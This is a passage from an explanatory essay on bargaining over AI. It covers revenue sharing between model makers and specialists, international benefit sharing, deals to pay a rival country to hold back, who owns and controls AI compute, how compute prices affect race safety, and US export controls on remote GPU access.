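Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model this bargain in three steps:

1. The model's maker and the specialist agree that the maker will get a fraction δ of the revenue.
2. The maker builds a model with performance α₀ and pays for that work.
3. The specialist adapts the model, which raises its performance to α₁, and pays for the adaptation.

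Revenue equals the final performance, α₁. If the maker and the specialist can't agree, both get nothing. In the simplest version, the maker brings the model to performance α₀ at a cost of c₀α₀², and the specialist raises it to α₁ at a cost of c₁(α₁ − α₀)², so an improvement twice as large costs four times as much.

We can solve the game by starting from the last step. The specialist's payoff is

(1 − δ)α₁ − c₁(α₁ − α₀)².

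A little more performance earns the specialist 1 − δ per unit and costs it 2c₁(α₁ − α₀) per unit. It stops when the two are equal, so it improves the model by (1 − δ)/(2c₁), however good the model was to begin with. By the same reasoning, the maker chooses α₀ = δ/(2c₀). The final performance is therefore

α₁ = δ/(2c₀) + (1 − δ)/(2c₁).

Suppose that c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 2, so improvements are twice as expensive for the specialist as for the maker. If the maker's share is δ, performance is (1 + δ)/4, the maker's payoff is δ/4, and the specialist's is (1 − δ)(1 + 3δ)/8. Maximin, which Laufer and colleagues call the egalitarian solution, makes the payoffs equal, so 3δ² = 1 and δ ≈ 0.58. The Nash solution gives δ ≈ 0.62, and the utilitarian solution gives δ = c₁/(c₀ + c₁) = 2/3.

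| Split | Maker's share | Performance (and revenue) | Maker's payoff | Specialist's payoff | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the specialist | 0.33 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| Maximin | 0.58 | 0.394 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.289 |
| Nash | 0.62 | 0.406 | 0.156 | 0.135 | 0.291 |
| Utilitarian | 0.67 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.292 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.70 | 0.425 | 0.175 | 0.117 | 0.291 |
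| Best for the maker | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

Here, the way revenue is split changes the total, which is 25% higher under the utilitarian split than under the one the specialist likes best. This differs from the university's cluster, which still has 200 hours after an hour is moved from one group to another.

Even a specialist that could dictate the terms would give the maker a third of the revenue. If the specialist kept everything, the maker would build nothing, and the specialist would have to do all the work itself, earning 0.125 instead of 0.167. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which lets outside developers sell iPhone apps and shares the revenue with them because the apps make the phone more valuable.

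The utilitarian rule gives a larger share to whoever can improve the product more cheaply. If the costs were reversed, the maker would get one-third instead of two-thirds. A specialist in a difficult field might find it unfair to get less because its work is harder.

Under every split in the table, both companies also invest too little, because each pays the full cost of its own improvements but gets only part of the revenue from them. A single owner of both companies would raise performance to 0.75 and earn a profit of 0.375. The two companies could match this by sharing costs in the same proportion as revenue. If they split both equally, each would earn 0.1875, more than either gets under any of the four bargaining rules. But they would have to trust each other's accounts, and each would have a reason to overstate its costs.

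### Specialists who contribute, free-ride or abstain

A general-purpose model usually has many specialists. Laufer and colleagues find that each one contributes (improves the model before selling it), free-rides (sells it unimproved) or abstains (doesn't use it). Two facts are usually enough to predict which: whether the specialist would profit from selling the model unimproved, and whether a first small improvement would earn more than it costs.

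Suppose a model's performance is 10 points, each point brings in £1 million in every field, and specialists keep 40% of the revenue.

- A translation company can add points for £100,000 each. It keeps £400,000 of the revenue from each one, so it contributes.
- A chatbot reseller would have to spend £600,000 per point. It free-rides and earns £4 million.
- A medical company has to spend £6 million on regulatory approval before it can sell anything. If points cost it £600,000 each, it abstains. If they cost £100,000, it contributes, provided it can add at least seven.

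The reseller still pays the maker £6 million, so the maker has no reason to turn it away. The maker could also cut its share from 60% to 30% to get the reseller to contribute. The reseller would then keep £700,000 from each point, which is more than the point costs.

The maker can negotiate a separate revenue share with each specialist or offer them all the same one. With separate shares, the utilitarian rule may leave a specialist with no revenue from its field, and maximin may leave the maker with no revenue from at least one field.

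### Consumers, safety and rival makers

The game counts only what the two companies earn. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a full analysis would also weigh the interests of consumers and others affected by the product. Suppose each unit of performance is worth 0.5 to consumers beyond what they pay. Including this in the total raises the maker's utilitarian share from 0.67 to 0.83, because the maker can improve performance more cheaply than the specialist can. The specialist's payoff falls from 0.125 to 0.073, so consumers gain partly at the specialist's expense.

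The original game also leaves out safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds safety and a regulator who can set minimum standards. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari find that a weak standard that applies only to specialists can make products less safe.

A simplified example keeps the same costs and a two-thirds share for the maker, but makes revenue depend on safety instead of performance. Without regulation, the maker brings safety to 0.33 and the specialist raises it to 0.42. A regulator then requires every finished product to reach 0.30. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lets the maker cut its own safety work to 0.08, because the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market. The product's safety falls to 0.30, the maker's payoff rises from 0.167 to 0.194, and the specialist's falls from 0.125 to almost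 nothing.

Stronger standards for both companies can work much better. If the maker's model has to reach 0.40 and the finished product 0.50, the maker earns 0.173 and the specialist 0.147. Both are better off than without regulation, and the product is safer. Each company wants the other to invest more, and the standards require both to do so.

Finally, the game has only one maker. If the specialist could earn 0.10 with a free open model, its disagreement point would improve. The Nash solution would then cut the maker's share from 0.62 to 0.49, and performance would fall from 0.41 to 0.37 because the maker would invest less. The fall in performance may not be realistic, since a maker with rivals also risks losing customers to a better model.

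### Two countries and a joint gain

Governments bargain over AI too. Suppose country A has chips and engineers, while country B has cheap electricity and a large market. Together they could gain 100 from AI, but without an agreement A would get 40 and B would get 10.

| Rule | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 65 | 35 |
| Maximin | 50 | 50 |
| Proportional to disagreement payoffs | 80 | 20 |

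Cooperation adds 50 to what the countries would have separately, and the Nash solution gives each country half of that gain. Proportional division doubles what each would have had alone, so A still has four times as much as B.

Both countries get more under any of the three rules than they would alone, so both could accept any of them. But if A could get 60 on its own, it would refuse an equal split, and B could get at most 40 from any deal A would accept.

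The results look different if the claimants are people instead of countries. Suppose A has 100 million people and B has 900 million. Under the Nash division, each person in A gets about 17 times as much as each person in B. Equal shares per person would give A only 10, which it would refuse. B's people could get at most 60 with A's consent.

### What countries can share

In a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three things that countries and companies can share:

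| What to share | Ways to share it | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Pooled or subsidized compute, training for engineers, open datasets | Countries can build systems for their own languages and needs | Chips are of little use without engineers, data and electricity |
| Access to models | Subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries, open models | Countries don't have to build the models themselves | Some users may misuse them, and about a third of the world lacks reliable internet access |
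| Financial proceeds | Company pledges, taxes that fund foreign aid, a global fund | Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most | Shareholders and taxpayers may object |

Price alone can keep people from using a model. In early 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average monthly income in the poorest group of countries. Companies could charge less there, but customers elsewhere might pretend to be in those countries to get the lower price.

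Dennis and colleagues describe three motives for sharing: helping poorer countries grow, letting them control their own technology, and serving the donor's foreign policy. Each motive suits a different form of sharing. Money is probably best for reducing poverty, because the recipient can choose how to spend it. Development resources do more for independence. A donor that wants influence may prefer to offer access through its own servers, because it can cut off the recipient later.

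They also list five obstacles to sharing the benefits. Sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread the benefits anyway. The parties who would have to pay may refuse. Wider access may make misuse or competition more dangerous. Rivalry between the leading countries may stop them from sharing anything valuable. Donors may use what they share to coerce recipients.

Markets have spread chatbots quickly, but that doesn't determine who gets the profits or the compute. In July 2026, the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* reported a UN panel's warning that uneven adoption could widen the gap between countries.

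Getting donors to pay is a more serious problem. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. Promises about AI have been similarly weak. The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, from the UN climate conference COP31, says that all countries need access to finance, data, computing capacity and skills to share in the benefits of using AI for climate action, but also that the pledge is voluntary and creates no new obligations.

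Companies could make binding promises to share future profits before those profits seem likely, while the expected cost is still low. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, they would commit to donating part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns and promised anything above it to a nonprofit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap.

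The two-country example also shows how sharing can lead to coercion. Suppose B comes to rely on A's models and closes its own AI programme, leaving it with nothing if A withdraws. If the two renegotiate, the Nash solution gives B 30 instead of 35. If B could instead get 30 from another supplier, its Nash share would rise to 45.

In July 2026, 29 countries, including Brazil, Russia and Serbia, signed an agreement to found the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). If the organization offers its members useful technology, they will be able to ask for more from the United States.

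Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, are less optimistic about countries that have to choose between two powerful suppliers. They expect most sharing to strengthen the United States and China, and point out that earlier benefit-sharing schemes did little to change the balance of power. For example, poorer countries have given researchers access to their genetic resources but usually have not received a fair share of the resulting medicines. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that countries with large markets should make their own demands. India was then OpenAI's second-largest market, so it could bargain with access to that market. A small country could gain similar leverage only by negotiating in a group.

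### Paying a rival to hold back

Leading countries can also share benefits in exchange for safety. Dennis and colleagues suggest making benefits conditional on joining an international agreement to reduce the risks of AI. Suppose a country would gain 12 from a risky AI programme that would cause 30 in expected harm to the rest of the world. Any payment between 12 and 30 for giving up the programme leaves both sides better off, and the Nash solution sets the payment at 21.

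No world government exists to enforce such a deal. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask when the parties would keep to it out of self-interest. In their model, a leading country and a lagging one decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money and sometimes produces a useful discovery, but it can also cause an accident that harms both countries. At some unknown point, one discovery will be a breakthrough that benefits the winner permanently and harms the loser.

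The countries can avoid a race by making a deal. The laggard gives up its research, and whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends for good. While it lasts, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to make the breakthrough first. Accidents are also less frequent because only one country is trying out new technology.

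Whether the deal works depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out of the race anyway. But if they are worth more and a lot depends on the breakthrough, the gap can be too large for the deal as well as too small. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one behind would rather race, and a leader three or more ahead would rather stop sharing.

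Paying the laggard in cash can fail, even though it seems simpler than sharing knowledge. The leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard stands still, so the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard expects this and will start racing before the gap gets that large. The leader expects that response and will stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so they never make the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this because the laggard always remains close enough to race. Cash does work under some conditions, including some in which sharing knowledge doesn't.

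A deal can work without either side monitoring the other perfectly. Even if the laggard could do research in secret, it may not want to when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would be very harmful. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the two sides can agree that the leader will share something on a fixed schedule. But an unlucky leader might have nothing new to share on the due date, and the deal would then collapse because the laggard couldn't tell bad luck from cheating.

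Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union at first proposed only restrictions. Other countries objected that they would be giving something up for nothing, and the final 1968 version guaranteed them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

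The treaty isn't the only reason for this, since some countries rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

AI makes the same bargain harder because a general-purpose model may have both peaceful and dangerous uses, whereas inspectors can usually tell a power station from a bomb. In Stafford and Trager's model, each discovery that the leader shares also brings the laggard closer to the breakthrough. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing too much may narrow the gap and tempt the laggard to race. This would matter most when a small lead greatly improves a country's chance of winning, because such races are usually more dangerous, as Emery-Xu,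 Park and Trager (2023) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

Paying for restraint is also morally troubling, because only countries that could otherwise cause trouble get paid. The country with the risky programme gets 21, while a poorer country with no AI programme gets nothing because it has nothing to give up. Rawls made the same objection to rewarding people according to their threats. The leading countries could still justify paying, since the payment may prevent a disaster, but it shouldn't count as a contribution to global fairness.

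### Parties with no seat in the bargain

Most countries have little say in agreements on AI governance made outside the UN. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN report that covers seven recent ones. Only G7 members, with about 9% of the world's population, had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

A country outside the deal may have a claim on the gains because the deal harms it, because it should have a vote, or because it is poor. Each ground leads to a different payment. Suppose A and B can still share 100, but their project also harms country C by 15, perhaps because cheap automation takes away C's customers. C has 5 to begin with. The table gives the payments for each ground.

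| Ground of C's claim | A gets | B gets | Payment to C | C ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | 65 | 35 | 0 | −10 |
| Compensation for harm | 57.5 | 27.5 | 15 | 5 |
| An equal vote (Nash) | 51.7 | 21.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| Need (maximin, with A's and B's consent) | 40 | 25 | 35 | 25 |

The claim to compensation is the strongest. A and B would be taking something from C without its agreement, and they could compensate C and still both be better off. Almost any theory of fairness would support compensation here, including theories that reject redistribution. The harm is also plausible. Dennis and colleagues note that AI could take over the labour-intensive work in which many poorer countries now have an advantage.

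Giving C a vote would bring it 11.7 more than compensation would, in return only for its consent. That seems excessive if the project would only cause C a small loss that A and B can repay in money. It seems fairer if the project could cause a disaster, because money might be useless afterwards and C can reasonably insist on deciding which risks its people run.

Under the argument from need, A gives up the most and ends up no better off than it would be without a deal. This argument is also the most disputed. Rawls did not extend his difference principle to relations between countries, so the argument can't rest on his authority, but anyone who thinks a person's claims shouldn't depend on where they were born can still make it.

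People may have a further claim because they helped make the models by writing some of the text used to train them. Dennis and colleagues describe a proposal for public data trusts, which would license data to developers for a share of the revenue. The people who supply the data would then be parties to the bargain, much like the specialist in the fine-tuning game. It is hard to say how large their share should be, because the developer could do without almost any single contribution but could not train the model if it lost them all.

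Even a country with a seat may not pass the benefits on to its people. Officials may keep money that goes to the government, while sending it directly to individuals means that foreigners decide how to spend a large sum in another country. Direct payments are probably better where a government is corrupt, but individuals can't use them to build a power grid.

Future people can't negotiate or threaten to walk away, so bargaining gives them nothing unless someone in the negotiation acts for them. In July 2026 two coalitions of campaigning groups called on a UN meeting to commit to "intergenerational justice", among other things (Association for Progressive Communications, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). One way to provide for future people is to adapt an option that Dennis and colleagues describe, in which a public fund buys shares in AI companies and distributes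 the dividends internationally. If the fund kept the shares and spent only the dividends, people born decades from now would also receive some of the gains.

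## When supply is privately owned and still growing

Most AI compute is privately owned, so a public fund could buy shares in AI companies. The owners of the compute decide how much to build as well as who gets to use it, so a rule for dividing today's chips can change how many chips exist in three years. This could not happen with the university's 200 GPU-hours a day.

### Who controls the supply

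Several steps in making AI chips depend on one or a few companies. Nvidia designs the largest share of the chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, for Nvidia and its competitors, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory for these chips. Running the chips takes a lot of electricity, so it also depends on utilities and grid operators. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

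Ownership of the chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, mainly thanks to chips it designs itself.

The companies that own compute are often not the ones that use it. Epoch AI also estimates how much the leading developers were using in December 2025, counted as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

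| Developer | Best estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. If an allocator applied maximin to chip ownership, OpenAI would look like one of the neediest claimants, although it probably used more compute than any other developer.

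The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total operating worldwide at roughly 16 million, so most AI compute went to other uses, such as choosing which posts and adverts to show people.

### Capacity sold in advance

Developers reserve compute years before they use it. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing. The obligations run to 2045, with about half falling before the end of 2030. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses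 the capacity. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time.

Such contracts reduce what is left for anyone who arrives later. Suppose a cloud company will have 1,000 units of compute in 2028 and has already sold 800. Ten new claimants can get at most 20 units each under equal shares, instead of 100. But the 800 units might not exist without the contracts, because lenders rely on customers' promises when they finance a data centre. A government could cancel the contracts and start again, but the next cloud company would then find it harder to borrow.

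Supply has grown fast under this system. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025 and that spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. But the price of a GPU-hour still rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, because demand grew even faster than supply.

### Many hands on the supply

Nobody can apply maximin or the Nash solution to the world's compute as the university could to its cluster, because no company or government controls all of it. Various parties can each shift some of it.

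Sellers allocate compute through prices. When the price of a GPU-hour rises by 30%, a laboratory with a fixed grant can buy 23% fewer hours. A company whose revenue is growing as fast as Anthropic's can pay more, so rising prices move compute towards it.

Governments can subsidize laboratories or build machines of their own. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, compares these options. Vouchers for commercial clouds are useful for small companies and researchers, but they may subsidize the companies that already dominate the market. Suppose a market has 1,000 GPU-hours to sell this month and buyers will spend $2,000 whatever the price, so an hour sells for $2. If the government gives laboratories $500 in vouchers, the price rises to $2.50. The laboratories get 200 hours that other buyers would have had, and the sellers collect the extra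 $500.

The vouchers do more good if sellers respond to the higher price by building more. A public machine would add computing hours directly, though it would take longer and its chips would come from the same few factories. Davies and Vipra also recommend that governments consider attaching conditions to the use of public compute. A government that buys in bulk could likewise require the seller to reserve a tenth of a new data centre for universities.

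Competition authorities can block mergers and stop a dominant supplier from abusing its position, but in the United States and the European Union a large market share isn't illegal in itself. An authority might stop a cloud company from cutting off a rival developer, but it has no general power to decide how many GPU-hours a university should get.

### Paying the builder to build

Suppose one of ten claimants can build new capacity, and how much it builds depends on how much it may keep. If it keeps a fraction *s*, it builds 1,000s units, and the nine others share the rest equally. The builder gets

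1,000s²

units, and each of the others gets 1,000s(1 − s)/9.

| Fraction the builder keeps | Units built | Builder | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (equal shares) | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 90 | 23.3 |
| 0.50 (maximin) | 500 | 250 | 27.8 |
| 0.55 (Nash) | 550 | 302.5 | 27.5 |
| 0.75 | 750 | 562.5 | 20.8 |
| 1.00 (utilitarian) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Moving from equal shares to *s* = 0.5 makes everyone better off, although the builder ends up with nine times as much as anyone else. Rawls accepted such inequalities under his difference principle, for example when higher pay leads productive people to produce more. The principle doesn't allow the builder to keep 55% here, because the others would lose a little, even though the builder would gain 52.5 units.

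The case for inequality depends on how much more the builder would build in return for a larger share. Suppose it would build 500 units even if it kept nothing, and 500*s* more if it kept a fraction *s*. Equal shares then give everyone 55 units, while letting the builder keep half leaves each of the others with only 41.7, so maximin now requires equal shares. Companies that want a larger share have a motive to exaggerate how much less they would build without it.

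The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to the original case as well, asking in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1992) why productive people need the extra reward. In the example, the builder could build 1,000 units and keep only a tenth, which would leave all ten claimants with 100 units each. The others get 27.8 only because the builder refuses to build that much for an equal share.

Cohen compared the usual argument for incentives to a kidnapper's argument for a ransom. The kidnapper argues that children should be with their parents, that this child won't be returned unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. A family friend could offer this argument as advice, but the kidnapper can't offer it as a justification, because the kidnapper's own choice makes the second premise true. Likewise, an economist can advise the nine claimants to accept *s* = 0.5, but if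 the builder makes the same argument, the claimants can ask why it won't build for less.

Cohen did not think builders were as bad as kidnappers. He accepted that paying incentives may be the sensible policy when people insist on them, and denied only that the resulting inequality is just. He also allowed extra pay for unusually hard work and some room for people to pursue their own interests.

Rawls's defenders reply that principles of justice apply to institutions, and that people who follow fair rules may seek the best deal they can get. Cohen answered that Rawls singled out institutions because they affect people's lives deeply, and that personal choices can do the same. His answer is fairly persuasive for AI compute, since five companies' decisions affect nearly three-quarters of it.

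Cohen's objection, though, depends on whether the builder is unable or just unwilling to build for less. Suppose 1,000 units cost so much that the builder has to rent 300 of them to outside customers to repay its loans. That leaves 700 units, or 70 for each of the ten claimants. The objection doesn't apply to those 300 units, which only cover costs, but it does apply to anything more the builder demands for itself. An official who accepts Cohen's view could therefore inspect the builder's costs, or have the government build the data centre if it can do so about as well.

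### When one developer's gain is another's loss

The example treats 27.8 units as better than 10, which is true for a hospital that uses compute to read X-rays but may be false for developers competing to build the best model. Suppose all ten claimants are in a race, and each claimant's chance of winning equals its share of the compute. With equal shares, everyone has a 10% chance. When the builder keeps half, its chance rises to 50% and every other claimant's chance falls to 5.6%, even though they have more compute than before. If only winning matters, maximin again favors equal shares, and the argument for rewarding the builder fails.

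Something similar could happen to the real supply. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. After two and a half years, they have about 41%. Everyone else's share has fallen from 80% to 59%, but they have more than 11 times as much compute as before. A university that wants to study proteins is far better off, while a start-up that wants to compete with the leaders is further behind.

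Competition can also endanger people who aren't competing. If a developer spends less on safety to keep up with rivals, a resulting accident could harm everybody, including people who never asked for compute.

### Compute prices and safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine how the price of compute affects this risk. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. If it spends X_p units on performance and X_s on safety, it achieves

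p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

Here *p* is performance and *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive its work on safety and performance is, and α and β measure how much each improves with more compute. The key number is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss.

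Suppose α and β are both 1/2, and compute becomes so cheap that a developer uses four times as much for each purpose. Performance doubles, and *s* is multiplied by 2^(1−θ):

- If θ is 0, *s* rises from 9 to 18, and the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 90% to about 95%.
- If θ is 1, nothing changes.
- If θ is 2, *s* falls to 4.5, and the chance falls to about 82%.

In reality the developer would also change how it divides its compute. Jensen and colleagues therefore calculated what two identical developers would do when each responds to the other. Higher compute prices made the outcome safer exactly when θ was greater than α/β. When better performance makes safety much harder, θ is high and cheaper compute makes the outcome less safe. But θ may be low if customers insist on safe products, as they might with self-driving cars, and then cheaper compute helps.

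An allocator could also subsidize only one developer. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the allocator wants, because nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can focus on safety. A moderate subsidy may make a disaster more likely by intensifying the race.

Jensen and colleagues also compare developers who differ in their ability to improve performance. When θ is high, halving the price for the more productive developer is usually safer than halving it for the other, because a developer with a secure lead can be careful without falling behind. At very high values of θ in their example, subsidizing neither is safest. When θ is low and every developer might cause a disaster, helping the less productive one is safer.

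Subsidizing the more careful developer can make a disaster more likely. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing a developer who believes safety is difficult is safer than subsidizing one who thinks it is trivially easy, but only when their beliefs are far apart. If the developers differ instead in how much they fear a disaster, subsidizing the less fearful one is often better, because the fearful developer won't cut many corners on safety when it falls behind, and the other cuts fewer once it is ahead.

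These results come from solving the model at many chosen values, not from a general proof. The model has a fixed prize and a single round of decisions, and no developer can enter or leave the race. Much less research exists on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, so an official can't simply look up θ. The model also leaves out the harm of one company becoming too powerful for anybody to challenge, which is the main danger of subsidizing a single developer heavily. The model is a good reason not to assume that equal compute makes a race safer, but it isn't enough to justify choosing which developer should win.

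### Export controls

The United States bars some claimants from buying certain chips. Since November 2023, its controls on chip sales to China have also covered Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from foreign data centres, much as OpenAI rents from American ones.

Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a company needs a US licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the details. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units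 each. Linked data centres are counted together, so renting 500 H100s to Chinese companies at each of two linked sites exceeds the threshold, although renting 500 in total does not.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that somebody will pass them on illegally. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the transaction.

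The argument for the rule is that rented chips are as good as owned ones for training a model. BIS (2026), the US agency that administers export controls, says remote computing must not become a way around existing restrictions. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes investigations of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. If a rival government could use the compute for weapons or cyberattacks, giving it access would endanger others, as would giving a criminal access to a restricted model. None of the rules for sharing a cluster requires an allocator to ignore that danger.

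But security doesn't explain every part of the policy. Since January 2026, BIS has considered sales of somewhat older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China case by case. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists several conditions for these sales, including testing and safeguards against remote access, which concern security, and certification that US supply is sufficient. The last gives American buyers first claim on the chips. The exemption for American companies may have a security reason, since US courts can reach them more easily, but it also gives them an advantage over a Malaysian competitor in the same town.

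China's Foreign Ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). It objected that the United States stretches the idea of national security too far and interferes in trade between China and other countries. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

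The objection has some force, because the controls apply to civilian as well as military companies, and Morrison Foerster describes the long-term aim as limiting Chinese companies' compute for both purposes. The threshold weakens the objection for small users, since a Chinese medical company could do a great deal with 700 rented H100s. A large commercial developer has a stronger complaint. The American answer is that nobody can reliably keep a powerful civilian model out of military hands. That is plausible, but the same argument would justify almost any restriction.

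Countries that are not the rule's main target also lose something. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Projects that depend on Chinese customers may now struggle to get funding, though data centres with other customers are less exposed. One unnamed former project manager guessed that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-East Asia might never be built.

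*Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, will let Washington require American companies to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He won't accept the American condition that Malaysia stop Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own market. Chinese investment improves Malaysia's disagreement point, so giving up that investment would weaken Malaysia's position in every later negotiation. Anwar conceded that Malaysia has "no other choice" but to attract foreign companies if it wants its chip industry to advance.

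Excluding one group of customers can even leave the remaining customers without compute. Suppose a Malaysian data centre company needs tenants for 800 of its planned 1,000 units before a bank will lend it the money to build. Chinese companies want 500 units and Malaysian companies want 400. Without the Chinese tenants, the bank refuses the loan, and the Malaysian companies get none of the 400 units they wanted. The chips would probably go to a data centre in another country, since TSMC can sell all the advanced chips it makes. The world would then have the same amount of compute, but less of it would be in Malaysia.
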